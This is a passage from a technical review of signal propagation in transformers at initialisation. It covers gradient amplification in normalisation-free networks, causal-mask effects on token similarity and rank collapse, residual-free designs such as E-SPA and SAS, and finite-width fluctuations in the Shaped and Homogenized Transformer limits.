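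The harder test used 120 images from CIFAR-100 and networks of 128 blocks. For each image he took q and p at the input from the data, averaged over tokens and pairs, and computed J from the output back to every fourth block. In the middle and final thirds of the network, the typical error was less than a factor of 1.25 for both Derf and pre-norm. Since J is a squared quantity, the error in the gradient's length is less than about 12 per cent, which is small next to the differences in the table.

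The early blocks fit less well because the tokens of a real image have very different norms and overlaps. With much smaller weights (c_att and c_mlp of about 0.005 and 0.011), these differences and the errors persisted into deeper blocks. Measuring J forward from the input also failed for pre-norm, where the first few blocks fix its overall scale, so he started from the eighth block instead.

The least accurate case combined ordinary MLP weights with attention weights large enough to make c_att 1.44, about 15 times the standard value. The terms that the simplified recursion drops are then no longer small. As in Cowsik and colleagues' gradient formula, a random change to the stream contains a part with weight 1/n that all tokens share, and each attention layer enlarges it, in this case by a factor of 1 + c_att/q. In a pre-norm network with nearly parallel tokens, the shared part grows in proportion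 to b and the rest as b^ζ. With c_att = 1.44, ζ is only 0.11, so over 128 blocks the shared part would reach about 40 per cent of the rest, compared with 3 per cent at standard weights. Alekseev therefore used an extended recursion that tracks the shared part separately. The fit improved but remained the worst of those tested, which he attributes to larger attention weights making J more sensitive to unequal tokens.

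### Training sweeps

If gradient amplification affects training, Derf should be more sensitive than pre-norm to depth and weight scale, and a smaller initial α should help. To test this, Alekseev trained vision transformers on CIFAR-100 with AdamW. The base model had 12 blocks and the usual GELU activations.

| What he varied | Pre-norm | Derf |
|---|---|---|
| Depth (accuracy after 20 epochs) | Roughly constant speed of learning at every depth | Slower with depth, then failure beyond a critical depth that is greater for smaller α |
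| Weight scale, up to 4 times the standard (15 epochs) | Stable throughout | Unstable beyond a certain scale, which is lower for larger α |
| Learning rate and warm-up (10 epochs) | – | At larger α, a lower learning rate helped strongly and a longer warm-up helped somewhat |
| Very small initial α (90 epochs) | – | α = 0.1 slowed learning substantially |

The weight-scale result is the closest to a quantitative test. The sweep excluded the query and key weights to avoid entropy collapse, so it changed only the constants c_att and c_mlp. Scaling the weights by 4 multiplies both by 256. The simplified recursion then gives a J across 12 blocks of a few tens for pre-norm and over a million for the error function with α = 1. Measured gradients also grew far more in Derf than in pre-norm at this scale.

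Other results show that amplification doesn't fully explain learning speed. At 12 blocks, pre-norm's measured amplification across the whole network was closest to that of Derf with α near 1.3. Yet Derf with α = 0.8 learned more slowly than pre-norm, and the speeds roughly matched only at α = 0.6. Adjusting the initial gain γ of the normalised network closed part of this gap.

J more plausibly acts through the forward pass than through the size of the gradients, because AdamW rescales them. When J is large, a step of a given size in an early block changes the output more, which would also explain why lowering the learning rate helped so much.

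The slowdown at α = 0.1 shows that the initial slope can be too small. The branches receive inputs of size roughly α√q, so a very small slope leaves them almost inactive, and their contribution has to grow during training. Freezing α at its starting value made training worse, which suggests that part of Derf's stability comes from adjusting the slope. Zhu and colleagues had observed the same adjustment in DyT, where α tracked the inverse of the activations' standard deviation throughout training.

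Each configuration had only one run, so the sweeps can show large changes, such as the depth at which Derf fails, but not small differences in accuracy. Most runs lasted 10 to 20 epochs, whereas full training on CIFAR-100 can take hundreds, so a network that looks slow after 15 epochs may still catch up. All the runs used one dataset and one family of models.

### Why the original models trained anyway

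The success of DyT and Derf is consistent with the theory. Both papers started most models at α = 0.5, and ViT-B and ViT-L have 12 and 24 blocks. At these depths and this slope, the recursion gives less amplification than in a pre-norm network. Zhu and colleagues also found that DyT at α = 0.5 was about as stable as layer normalisation across learning rates and model sizes. Their ViT-L diverged when α started above 0.6, and a lower learning rate restored stability. Alekseev later found the same pattern in Derf.

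The failure without tanh, by contrast, must have arisen during training, probably because nothing limited the growth of the activations. With α = 0.5 and weights of standard deviation 0.02, a purely linear function amplifies the squared gradient by a factor of only about 1.7 over 12 blocks, and the network learned for a while before it diverged.

Language models needed more adjustment. Zhu and colleagues multiplied the embeddings by a learned number that starts at √d, because the activations were otherwise too small for training to progress. They also chose the starting slopes by comparing the loss after training on 30 billion tokens.

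| Model | Width | Blocks | Best initial α before attention | Best initial α elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 5,120 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA 70B | 8,192 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

The largest model uses a slope so small that the curve bends only for coordinates near 20, so the network starts far from the saturated regime where the stretched exponential applies. The smaller slopes before the MLPs also make sense, because the direct amplification comes almost entirely from the MLP branches.

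The effect of depth is harder to reconcile with the recursion. In a separate sweep at fixed width, the best slopes were identical for 8, 16, 32 and 64 blocks, although in theory keeping gradient growth constant over eight times the depth requires a slope almost three times smaller. Of the two, only width affected the best slope, which a fixed weight standard deviation would explain, because c_mlp then grows as d². Output weights that shrink with depth, as in GPT-2, would remove the predicted effect of depth. Without a sweep that holds both constants fixed, it is unclear whether the recursion fails here or the initialisation compensates.

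Later tests on language models have been less favourable to DyT. In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026), two of six runs with a Llama-type model of about 89 million parameters failed to converge, while no GPT-2-type run stalled at the start. The paper suggests that Llama's SwiGLU layers enlarge activations until the tanh saturates. DyT also helped with 1 million tokens of training text but hurt with 118 million, which fits the higher training losses that Chen, Lu and colleagues measured. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, describe DyT as fragile at depth. Their method reintroduces activation statistics, with one exact computation per block, to keep the tanh inputs out of its flat range, and it still trains 1.6 per cent faster than a standard normalisation layer.

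## Causal masks: when token positions are not interchangeable

Most of the calculations so far let every token attend to every other one, as BERT and image classifiers do. A language model that predicts the next token applies a *causal mask*, which sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero, because otherwise the model could copy the next token from its input. The softmax at position t then runs over the first t tokens only.

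The recursion's single q and single p describe a sequence only if its tokens are interchangeable. Tokens under a causal mask are not interchangeable, because the first attends only to itself while the thousandth averages a thousand vectors.

### Averaging over the tokens so far

Suppose the attention weights at position t all equal 1/t, the input tokens are perpendicular with q = 1, and c_att = 1. The output at position t is then a mean of t perpendicular vectors, which has variance 1/t. For an earlier position s, the two outputs have the first s tokens in common, with weight 1/s in one output and 1/t in the other. Their overlap is s/(st) = 1/t, so the cosine similarity is

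(1/t) / √((1/s)(1/t)) = √(s/t).

Positions 1 and 100 have a similarity of 0.1, and positions 50 and 100 have a similarity of 0.71. Without the causal mask, uniform attention would give every pair a similarity of 1.

The average squared norm and the average of √(s/t) are no longer enough to describe such a sequence. The average of √(s/t) over all pairs is 2/3 in any long sequence, but the standard deviation is 0.24, and individual pairs range from almost 0 to almost 1. The squared norm also varies widely with position. For 1,000 tokens its average is 0.0075, and the first ten positions account for 39 per cent of the total.

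If the inputs already have similarity ρ, the variance at position t becomes ρ + (1 − ρ)/t, and the overlap with every earlier position has the same value. The simplified recursion drops the term (1 − ρ)/t for long sequences, but here the term depends on position, so a longer sequence does not make it smaller for the early tokens. With ρ = 0.25, the variance comes within 5 per cent of its limit at position 60. With ρ = 0.005, which is about what repeated words alone contribute, it does not get that close until position 4,000.

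A causal transformer can therefore distinguish token positions before training. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, showed this in a random, frozen model without positional embeddings, the vectors that normally encode each token's position. Position could be inferred from the shrinking variance, and the effect persisted in a fully pretrained model. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found the counterpart of √(s/t) in both random and trained models, where nearby tokens have more similar vectors than distant ones.

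### Early positions never average out

The mask also limits how well the law of large numbers applies, because the softmax sum at position t has only t terms and its relative spread therefore depends on t rather than n. The table's values hold for perpendicular inputs, with uniform weights in the two middle columns and independent scores of variance 1 in the last.

| Position t | Output variance | Similarity to position 100 | Relative spread of the softmax sum |
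|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 | irrelevant: the only weight is 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 41% |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.71 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 4% |

At position 2, the difference between the two scores is Gaussian with standard deviation 1.41, so one of the two tokens gets more than 80 per cent of the weight in about a third of random draws. The expected output variance is 0.64, compared with 0.5 for uniform weights. As with full attention, adding heads reduces this randomness but increasing width does not.

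### Collapse onto the first token

Stacking causal attention layers still makes tokens alike, but more slowly than full attention does. The matrix of uniform causal weights is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The largest eigenvalue below 1 is 1/2, so the distances between tokens eventually halve with every layer. All tokens converge to the first one, which attends only to itself. After l layers, the second token is (1 − 2^(−l)) x₁ + 2^(−l) x₂, up to the random matrices that all positions share.

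Late positions take several layers to converge with the first. A path back from position 1,000 moves at each layer to a position chosen uniformly from the current one and those before it, and reaches the first token after 8.5 layers on average. A second layer raises the similarity of positions 1 and 100 from 0.10 to 0.37, and that of positions 50 and 100 from 0.71 to 0.95.

The doubly exponential convergence that Dong and colleagues proved for full attention depends on all tokens having nearly the same attention weights once the tokens are nearly alike. Under a causal mask, the rows of the attention matrix differ even when all the scores are equal, because each row covers a different number of tokens.

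Wu and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They treat a mask as a directed graph and look for a *centre node*, a token that every other token can attend to directly or through intermediates. If there is one, the spread of the tokens after l layers is at most a constant times

(1 − ε^r)^(l/r),

where ε is the smallest attention weight that the mask allows and r is the number of steps from the centre node to the farthest token. The theorem needs query and key weights of bounded size and value matrices whose product stays bounded, but the weights need not be random. For a causal mask, the centre node is the first token and r = 1. The bound is loose, since ε is at most 1/n. With 1,000 tokens it guarantees a reduction of only 0.1 per cent per layer, while uniform causal weights eventually achieve 50 per cent. It does suggest that masks with a small attention window, which have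 a large r, slow the collapse.

Layer normalisation does not necessarily prevent collapse. Wu and colleagues showed that normalised causal attention still collapses exponentially if the value matrices are orthogonal (they preserve lengths and angles) and no two input tokens have a negative overlap. Other value matrices can avoid it. Their example has two tokens in two dimensions, zero queries and keys, and the same value matrix in every layer, which maps (a, b) to (a, wa + b) with w > 1. The first token can settle at (0, 1) and, with w = 2, the second at (−0.5, −0.87). Averaging the two and applying the value matrix gives (−0.25, −0.43), which is the second token at half its length, and normalisation restores the full length. Without normalisation, the cancellation would not last. The example relies on one particular value matrix, whereas a random network draws a new one in every layer.

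They also passed 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens through BERT-like networks with four kinds of mask. With attention alone, the spread fell exponentially under every mask, and more slowly under the local ones. Some of that fall may only reflect shrinking vectors, because they measured the spread in absolute terms and, at the standard initialisation, each unnormalised attention layer shortens vectors by a factor of at least three. Adding normalisation kept the spread of untrained networks well above zero. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, since a large random value matrix preserves angles almost as well as an orthogonal one. Dropout would explain it if it was active in the untrained networks.

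### Two theories for full attention, tested on causal networks

Cowsik and colleagues measured the angle and gradient exponents with a causal mask but could not derive them. Both exponents tended to be higher than with full attention, so the lines where they equal zero moved to smaller weights and branch scales. The paper concludes that deeper causal models need smaller branch scales.

The 1/t rule explains the direction of the shift. Full uniform attention preserves 1/n of the squared size of a small random change to the tokens, or 0.4 per cent for 256 tokens. With a causal mask, the fraction is 1/t at position t, which averages 2.4 per cent over the 256 positions. More of the change gets through, so the gradient exponent rises. The outputs at different positions also keep some of their differences, so attention draws the tokens together slightly less and the angle exponent rises.

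Giorlandino and Goldt argued that their two-number theory still holds for late tokens. Early tokens attend to too little of the sequence to have equal overlaps, but the overlaps gradually become equal at later positions. In a long causal sequence, they therefore expect rank collapse among the later tokens but not across the whole sequence. This is compatible with the theorem of Wu and colleagues because that theorem fixes the length and lets the depth grow, while Giorlandino and Goldt let the length grow at a given depth.

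They tested the claim on a 50-layer post-norm causal network of width 720, with sequences of about 200 tokens and three values of the score scale β, averaging over 10 random draws and 10 sequences. For the last 50 tokens, the measured similarities followed the theoretical curves closely and varied little. For the first 50, they deviated from the curves, and averaging over the whole sequence gave a result in between. The 1/t term explains the difference, because it falls from 1 to 0.02 over the first 50 positions but only from 0.007 to 0.005 over the last 50.

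The test supports using the two-number recursion for most of a long text, but it provides little evidence about the start, where every causal model also has to make predictions.

### Choosing the similarities in advance

One can choose the similarities in a causal network, rather than predict them, and then solve for the attention weights that produce them. *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts* (He, Martens and colleagues, 2023) used this approach to train transformers without residual connections or normalisation, which it calls vanilla transformers.

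They begin with attention layers only, a single attention matrix A_l for all heads in layer l, and orthogonal value and output matrices. Let Σ_l be the n × n matrix of token overlaps after layer l. Then

Σ_l = A_l Σ_{l−1} A_lᵀ

holds exactly at any width, because orthogonal matrices leave overlaps unchanged. The task is to keep Σ_l well behaved with weights that are non-negative, as a softmax requires, and zero for later tokens, as the mask requires.

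The identity matrix satisfies all these conditions, since each token then attends only to itself. But the softmax can produce it only from scores so extreme that no gradient reaches the queries and keys. *Value-SkipInit*, the simplest of their three methods, replaces the attention matrix by αI + βA, with trainable α and β that start at 1 and 0. They treat it as a baseline because it amounts to a skip connection around the attention weights.

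The other two methods use the Cholesky factorisation, which writes a matrix of overlaps as C Cᵀ with C lower triangular. Setting

A_l = C_l C_{l−1}⁻¹

makes neighbouring factors cancel in the product of all layers. Starting from perpendicular tokens, the overlaps after layer l are then exactly C_l C_lᵀ, the chosen matrix.

In a two-token example, the second token needs weights of 0.6 on the first token and 0.8 on itself to raise their similarity from 0 to 0.6. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 in the next layer takes weights of 0.35 and 0.75. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.6 would take weights of −0.47 and 1.33, but softmax cannot produce negative weights. The similarities can therefore stay the same or rise from layer to layer but never fall, and the method controls how fast they rise.

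The weights 0.6 and 0.8 add up to 1.4, whereas softmax weights add up to 1, so He et al. multiply the output at each position by a fixed number to compensate. Without this factor, later tokens would shrink, as they do under uniform causal averaging. To get the right proportions, they add the logarithms of the target weights to the attention scores and initialise W_Q at zero. The query-key scores are then zero, so the softmax returns the target proportions exactly. Because the attention weights are not random, the early positions cause no difficulty. The method is still approximate because the embeddings are perpendicular only at large width, and it needs a small correction for repeated tokens.

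They tried two families of similarity matrix:

- *U-SPA* gives all pairs the same similarity, which rises with depth to 0.8.
- *E-SPA* sets the similarity of positions s and t to exp(−γ|s − t|), with γ falling to 0.005 in the last block. Tokens 100 positions apart then end at 0.61.

Causal averaging by itself gives positions s ≤ t a correlation of √(s/t), which equals exp(−½ |ln s − ln t|). E-SPA's correlations also decay exponentially, but with the distance between the positions rather than between their logarithms.

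The construction assumes that the MLPs leave the similarities unchanged, because correcting for them exactly could require negative weights. The assumption is roughly true if the activation functions are close to linear, and He and colleagues reshaped them to be so in most of their runs.

### Trainable, but five times slower

The main experiments used Adam to train causal models with 36 blocks on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. A standard transformer without residual connections was untrainable even with layer normalisation, and its training loss stuck at about 7.5. All three methods trained without residual connections or normalisation. With the same reshaped activation function, E-SPA reached a training loss of 2.79, U-SPA 2.99 and Value-SkipInit 3.26, averaged over three runs. Adding layer normalisation changed the results little and sometimes made them worse.

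U-SPA and E-SPA both prevent collapse, so preventing collapse cannot explain the gap between them. E-SPA also biases attention scores towards recent tokens throughout training. Some established position encodings do the same, so this bias may have helped regardless of the initial similarities.

The cost was speed. On C4, a large collection of web text, the 32-block vanilla E-SPA model needed about five times as many training steps as a standard pre-norm transformer to reach the same loss. Deeper vanilla models started more slowly still, as these training losses on WikiText-103 show:

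| Training steps | 36 blocks | 72 blocks | 108 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 3.42 |
| 400,000 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.78 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.21 |

Restoring residual connections, with squared scales that sum to one, removed the delay. After 50,000 steps on C4, E-SPA with these connections and no normalisation matched the pre-norm baseline's validation perplexity of 24.7. Adding normalisation lowered it to 24.0. Controlling the initial similarities was enough to make a 108-block vanilla network trainable, but residual connections evidently also speed up learning in some other way.

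### Recovering the speed

He and Hofmann (2023), in *Simplifying Transformer Blocks*, traced much of the delay to the value and output matrices. They trained an 18-block causal model of width 768 to generate code, at first removing only the residual connections around attention and keeping those around the MLPs. They used Shaped Attention, proposed earlier by Noci and colleagues, which replaces the attention matrix A with αI + βA − γC. Here C is the attention matrix when all scores are zero. Under a causal mask, the first t entries in row t of C are 1/t and the rest are zero. If the queries start at zero and α = β = γ = 1, A equals C and the last two terms cancel, so each token initially attends only to itself.

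If one leaves out the MLPs, such a network starts as a long product of value and output matrices, and deep linear networks of this kind learn slowly without residual connections. In a pre-norm network, the residual stream makes each branch count for less, which has the same effect as a lower learning rate for the branch weights. He and Hofmann imitated this by writing each value and output matrix as

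W = W_init + β_V ΔW,

with W_init fixed, ΔW trainable from zero, and β_V small. The initial forward pass is the same for every β_V, so no calculation of activations at initialisation could distinguish these networks. Yet a smaller β_V recovered much of the lost speed, and choosing the identity for W_init instead of a random orthogonal matrix closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

The best choice of β_V was zero, which removes the two matrices. When He and Hofmann let the network learn how far to move away from the identity, it returned to the identity in almost every layer, and its final loss was slightly worse (1.194 against 1.178). They offered only partial explanations, one being that the matrices are linear and so add little capacity. Trainable matrices were better again once the residual connection around attention was restored, so the finding applies only to networks without that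 connection.

Removing the MLP's residual connection as well was harder, and nearly linear activation functions did not avoid the slowdown. He and Hofmann instead fed attention and the MLP the same input and added their outputs. Because attention starts as the identity, it carries the input forward as a residual connection would. This block, SAS-P, has no explicit residual connections, while SAS keeps the one around the MLP.

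They also tested both blocks outside the causal setting, in a BERT model trained for 24 hours on one consumer graphics card. They averaged the scores over three runs on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

| Block | GLUE score | Parameters (millions) | Training steps per hour, relative to pre-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 78.9 | 120 | 1 |
| Value-SkipInit | 78.0 | 120 | 0.95 |
| SAS | 78.4 | 101 | 1.09 |
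| SAS-P | 78.3 | 101 | 1.16 |

The differences in score are within the variation between runs. In the causal model, both block designs matched pre-norm step for step at depths of 18 and 72 blocks, whereas Value-SkipInit learned more slowly at 72 blocks than at 18. The match also held when He and Hofmann trained three times longer, on about 2 billion tokens. Also removing normalisation slightly reduced training speed per step, and some sequences then produced invalid numbers during fine-tuning, so they kept normalisation in their recommended blocks. Their models had between 100 and 300 million parameters.

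More recent attempts to remove residual connections have also focused on the attention matrix. *Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) reports that, in limited tests, a vision transformer with neither residual connections nor normalisation generalised as well as a standard one and trained almost as fast. According to *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026), Ji and colleagues achieved competitive performance in 2026 by initialising attention so that no direction of the signal grows or shrinks much more than the others, but very deep versions are still hard to train.

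## Finite width, heads and depth: the fluctuations that averages leave out

The recursions for q and p predict averages over many random draws of the weights, but a training run starts from a single draw. That draw can deviate from the average because some random sums vary from one draw to the next. In one attention layer, the size of the deviation depends mostly on the number of heads and the magnitude of the attention scores. Over a whole network, it depends on the ratio of depth to width.

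### Attention outputs as mixtures of Gaussians

Suppose the tokens are perpendicular and normalised, and one head's attention weights are fixed. If the width is large, each coordinate of the head's output is then Gaussian, with variance proportional to Y, the sum of the token's squared attention weights. A new draw of the query and key matrices changes the weights and therefore Y. Across draws, the output is a mixture of Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian however large the width.

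The excess kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are. It is the fourth moment divided by the squared variance, minus 3, which makes it zero for a Gaussian. For the mixture it equals 3 Var(Y)/E[Y]². With H independent heads the variances average out, so

excess kurtosis = 3 Var(Y) / (H E[Y]²).

| Perpendicular tokens | Average Y | Excess kurtosis, 1 head | Excess kurtosis, 12 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
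| 2 tokens, score variance 1 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 tokens, score variance 1 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Very long sequence, β = 1.8 | 0.21 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

The last row lies above the threshold that Giorlandino and Goldt found, above which the softmax sum stops averaging out and a few random tokens receive most of the attention. A single head's output is far from Gaussian only in this regime.

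Overlap between tokens weakens the effect further, because the output variance is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)Y and only the second term is random. With ρ = 0.1, a score variance of 1 and 1,000 tokens, the output variance differs between draws by less than half a per cent. The randomness of the scores matters mainly when the scores are large or when a token has few others to attend to, as at the start of a causal sequence.

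*Infinite attention* had shown the effect in a layer of width 1,000. The histogram for one head clearly differed from a Gaussian curve with the same mean and variance, while the histogram for 100 heads matched such a curve.

The theorem in that paper requires infinitely many heads, whereas Sakai and colleagues kept the number fixed. They first prove that the scores become jointly Gaussian and independent of any single coordinate of the value vectors. This is plausible because a score is a sum over all coordinates, to which each contributes a vanishing share. They then treat the scores as given and show that the outputs converge to a Gaussian whose variance depends on the scores.

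They checked the result with four tokens and 50,000 random draws per estimate. With two heads, the gap between the measured and predicted distributions shrank steadily as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. At a width of 256, the prediction was accurate with both 1 head and 256 heads. The proof assumes that every head has full d × d matrices, unlike in real models, so they also tested 64-dimensional heads at widths of 64, 256 and 1,024, and the agreement remained close. All of this concerns one layer, and they describe the extension to many layers as an open difficulty.

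The infinite-head limit is easier to reason about but hard to calculate with. *Infinite attention* used Gaussian limits to classify images without training a network. Its attention-based predictors reached 80.6 and 80.7 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 80.4 per cent for the previous best of their kind. None of these predictors combined the softmax with the standard division by √d, because the two together have no closed formula.

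### Head size matters more than width

The scores are only approximately Gaussian in a head of finite width. With H heads, the query and key vectors have d_h = d/H coordinates, and a score is a sum of d_h products divided by √d_h. The product of two independent Gaussians has an excess kurtosis of 6, so the score has an excess kurtosis of 6/d_h. This is about 0.09 in the original transformer, which has 64 coordinates per head.

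The query vector has a larger effect because every score in a row shares it. Its squared length scales the variance of the whole row, and varies between tokens with a relative standard deviation of √(2/d_h), or 18 per cent at d_h = 64. Some tokens therefore start with slightly sharper attention than others, however wide the model is.

Dinan, Yaida and Zhang (2023), in *Effective Theory of Transformers at Initialization*, worked out how the initial weights must scale with width to keep activations of order one. For the attention and MLP matrices, their rules agree with the 1/d convention used in the recursion. Word embeddings are an exception because each token selects a single row of the embedding table instead of summing over the vocabulary, so the variance of the table's entries should stay fixed as d grows. If the model reuses this table to produce its output, each output value sums d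 terms of order one and needs an extra factor of 1/√d.

The expansion by Dinan and colleagues also shows that replacing random sums by averages introduces a relative error of order 1/d in the layer normalisation and the MLP, but of order 1/d_h in attention. They did not calculate the coefficients, saying that doing so would quadruple the length of their paper and was unnecessary for finding the scaling rules.

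As expected, the theory becomes more accurate as MLPs grow, but it is doubtful that the same holds for attention, because designers have mostly added heads instead of enlarging them. The original transformer had 8 heads of 64 coordinates, and GPT-3 has 96 heads of 128. The width grew 24-fold between the two, while the error in the attention calculation only halved.

Dividing the scores by d_h instead of √d_h would remove the randomness altogether, because the scores then shrink towards zero as d_h grows. At a width of 256, Sakai and colleagues found such scores tightly packed around zero. The output becomes Gaussian for any number of heads, but attention turns into a plain average of the tokens. *Infinite attention* avoided this by starting the query and key matrices equal, which gives each token its largest score with itself. Even so, it proved that no fixed attention weights in this limit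 can reproduce a convolution, whereas random weights under the √d scaling can.

### Small errors multiply with depth

The errors of a single layer are small, but in a deep network they can accumulate. The simplest case is a chain of random matrices without skip connections. If W has entries of variance 1/d, each coordinate of Wx is an independent Gaussian with variance q. The new squared norm is then q times the average of d squared standard Gaussians, and this average has mean 1 and variance 2/d. After L layers,

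q_L = q_0 r_1 r_2 … r_L,

where the factors r are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since ln(1 + ε) is about ε − ε²/2, each ln r has mean −1/d and variance 2/d, and the central limit theorem applies to the sum over layers:

ln(q_L/q_0) is approximately Gaussian with mean −L/d and variance 2L/d.

The squared norm itself is therefore *log-normal*. Its average stays exactly at its starting value, but its typical value falls.

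A skip connection changes this result. Suppose a branch output y has the same squared norm as the stream x, and the network multiplies it by 1/√L, the scale that also keeps the tokens from becoming parallel. The main source of randomness is then the cross term 2x·y/(d√L), which has mean zero, and its ratio to q has variance 4/(dL). Summed over L blocks, this variance is 4/d, which doesn't depend on depth.

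The following table compares two shapes, starting from q = 1. The last row is relative to the expected value.

| | d = 100, L = 100 | d = 4,096, L = 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of ln q, no skip connections | −1 | −0.015 |
| Variance of ln q, no skip connections | 2 | 0.029 |
| Average q | 1 | 1 |
| Median q | 0.37 | 0.985 |
| Range containing two thirds of networks | 0.09 to 1.5 | 0.83 to 1.17 |
| Same range with 1/√L branches | 0.80 to 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

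In the narrow chain, about three networks in four end with a squared norm below the average, and roughly 8 per cent of networks account for half of that average. Two such networks drawn with different random seeds can easily differ in squared norm by a factor of seven. Averaging over many draws gives q = 1, as the theory predicts, but can hide the fact that almost no single network has q close to 1. In the wide chain, the average describes each network fairly well.

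ReLU increases the fluctuations because which units are active is also random. With the weight variance of 2/d that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced, each layer multiplies the squared norm by a factor with variance 5/d instead of 2/d. At d = L = 100, the median squared norm would be 0.08 times its initial value. The same random factors act on gradients in the backward pass and cause the shift in the edge of chaos that Caesar found.

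### What normalisation controls

Most real transformers normalise the input of each branch, which limits fluctuations in the squared norm even more effectively than scaling the branches down. A normalised branch produces an output of nearly predictable variance, whatever the norm of the stream. The stream after L blocks is then its starting vector plus a sum of nearly Gaussian vectors, which is itself nearly Gaussian. At any depth, its squared norm has a relative standard deviation of at most √(2/d), where d is the width. This is about 5 per cent at a width of 768 and 2 per cent at 4,096.

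Normalisation does not do the same for gradients or for the differences between nearly parallel tokens. Both remain products of L random factors, which fits the roughly log-normal spread of 1 − ρ that Cowsik and colleagues measured.

The spread of gradients is modest in practice, though. In a pre-norm network, the variance of the logarithm of the squared gradient is about 4/d times the logarithm of its total growth. In Alekseev's standard vision transformer, with 12 blocks and width d = 768, the squared gradient grows about fourfold, so its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.09. At the same width, 128 blocks would raise the growth to about 21-fold and the standard deviation to only 0.13.

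### The Shaped Transformer

The fluctuations vanish if the width goes to infinity first, and the chain above dies out if the depth does. In *The Shaped Transformer*, Noci, Li and colleagues (2023) let both grow together, with L/d approaching a fixed number T. They wanted a limit that keeps the randomness of a real network and is still simple enough to analyse.

Their networks have no layer normalisation. Each branch updates the stream as x → λx + γF(x), with λ² + γ² = 1, and γ stays the same as the network gets deeper. Let V be the n × n matrix of token overlaps, with the squared norms on its diagonal. A step of the right size changes V by

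V → V + b(V)/d + (random term of order 1/√d).

After Td steps, the predictable changes add up to something of order T and the random ones to something of order √T. In the limit, V follows a *stochastic differential equation*, which describes a quantity that drifts and receives continual small random kicks:

dV = b(V) dt + Σ(V)^(1/2) dB,  t = layer/d.

Here b is the drift, Σ is the covariance of the kicks, and B is Brownian motion, the limit of a random walk with very small steps.

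Ordinary attention does not fit this scheme, because its averaging changes V by an amount of order one in every layer, however small the scores are. Noci and colleagues therefore introduced Shaped Attention, which He and Hofmann later used in a more general form:

A = I + softmax(scores) − (1/n) 11ᵀ.

Without the average, what remains of the softmax is close to zero, and the identity I makes each token attend mostly to itself.

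They also divided the scores by an extra √d, which gives the scores a standard deviation of order 1/√d. Their effect on V is proportional to their square, so it is of order 1/d per layer, as the limit requires. The same weak scaling turns ordinary attention into averaging, but it is harmless here because the average has already been subtracted from the modified matrix.

The MLP needs similar treatment, because an ordinary ReLU raises the similarity of tokens by a fixed amount per layer. Noci and colleagues therefore gave the function slopes of 1 + c₊/√d for positive inputs and 1 + c₋/√d for negative ones. This makes it so close to linear that the rise in similarity per layer is also of order 1/d.

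For a single token, the attention equation reduces to the log-normal law, with

variance of ln q = 2γ²(2 − γ²) L/d.

Setting γ = 1 recovers 2L/d, and setting γ² = 1/L gives about 4/d. Reducing the branch scale therefore has an effect similar to reducing the depth. Noci and colleagues contrast their limit with one by Soufiane Hayou and Greg Yang, in which the branches have scale 1/√L. In that case the fluctuations vanish and it makes no difference whether the width or the depth grows first.

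For many tokens, the drift is a cubic function of the overlaps. If all tokens share one q and one p, attention enlarges q and p in the same proportion, at a rate of about γ²(q − p)²/(τ₀² n) per unit of t, where τ₀ is a constant in the scaling of the scores. The drift therefore does not make the tokens more alike, and in a long sequence it almost disappears. The drawback is that the untrained layer barely mixes the tokens.

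#### Simulations and training

In networks of shaped attention 200 wide and 150 layers deep, with γ² = 1/8 and an initial similarity of 0.2, the distribution of the final similarity over 4,096 samples agreed closely with the equation's prediction. This is a demanding test, because at this shape ln q has a standard deviation of about 0.6, a spread that no theory of averages could describe. All three changes were necessary. Removing the identity, the subtraction or the extra √d, singly or in pairs, made the overlaps degenerate at large depth.

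The cubic drift could in principle make the equation's solution blow up in finite time. Such explosions occurred only in tests designed to cause them, with input vectors ten times the normal length and a large γ, and a smaller γ delayed them.

In brief training runs of 100,000 steps, models with 18 or 24 blocks, a width of 768 and no normalisation learned to fill in masked words in Wikipedia articles and books. In the *recover* version, the modifications faded out over the first 4,000 steps, leaving an ordinary transformer without normalisation. In the *learn* version, the network trained the strength of each modification. The ranges cover three initial values of γ between 0.05 and 0.2, and each loss is an average over four seeds.

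| Blocks | Pre-norm test loss | Learn | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2.07 | 2.06 to 2.07 | 2.03 to 2.04 |
| 24 | 2.01 | 2.02 to 2.09 | 2.00 |

The modified networks matched the baseline, although they diverged for larger γ. They trained much more slowly when the modifications were held fixed. At the highest learning rate shown, entropy collapse occurred in the baseline but not in the recover version. The modified networks also scored higher on three language-understanding tasks, but this is weak evidence because on one of them every network scored between 48 and 53 per cent, about the level of guessing.

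None of these runs tests the joint limit, because with 24 blocks and a width of 768, L/d is 0.03, and at γ = 0.2 the predicted standard deviation of ln q is only about 0.1. The results support recentred attention as a way to start training without normalisation, but they provide little evidence about whether the stochastic equation predicts anything about training.

### Homogenized Transformers

A second limit keeps normalisation and takes many small steps instead of many strong ones. *Homogenized Transformers*, published in April 2026, studies post-norm networks made only of attention layers. Every layer and head draws new weights, and the network rescales each token to length 1 after every step:

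x_s → N(x_s + (η/H) Σ_h (output of head h for token s)).

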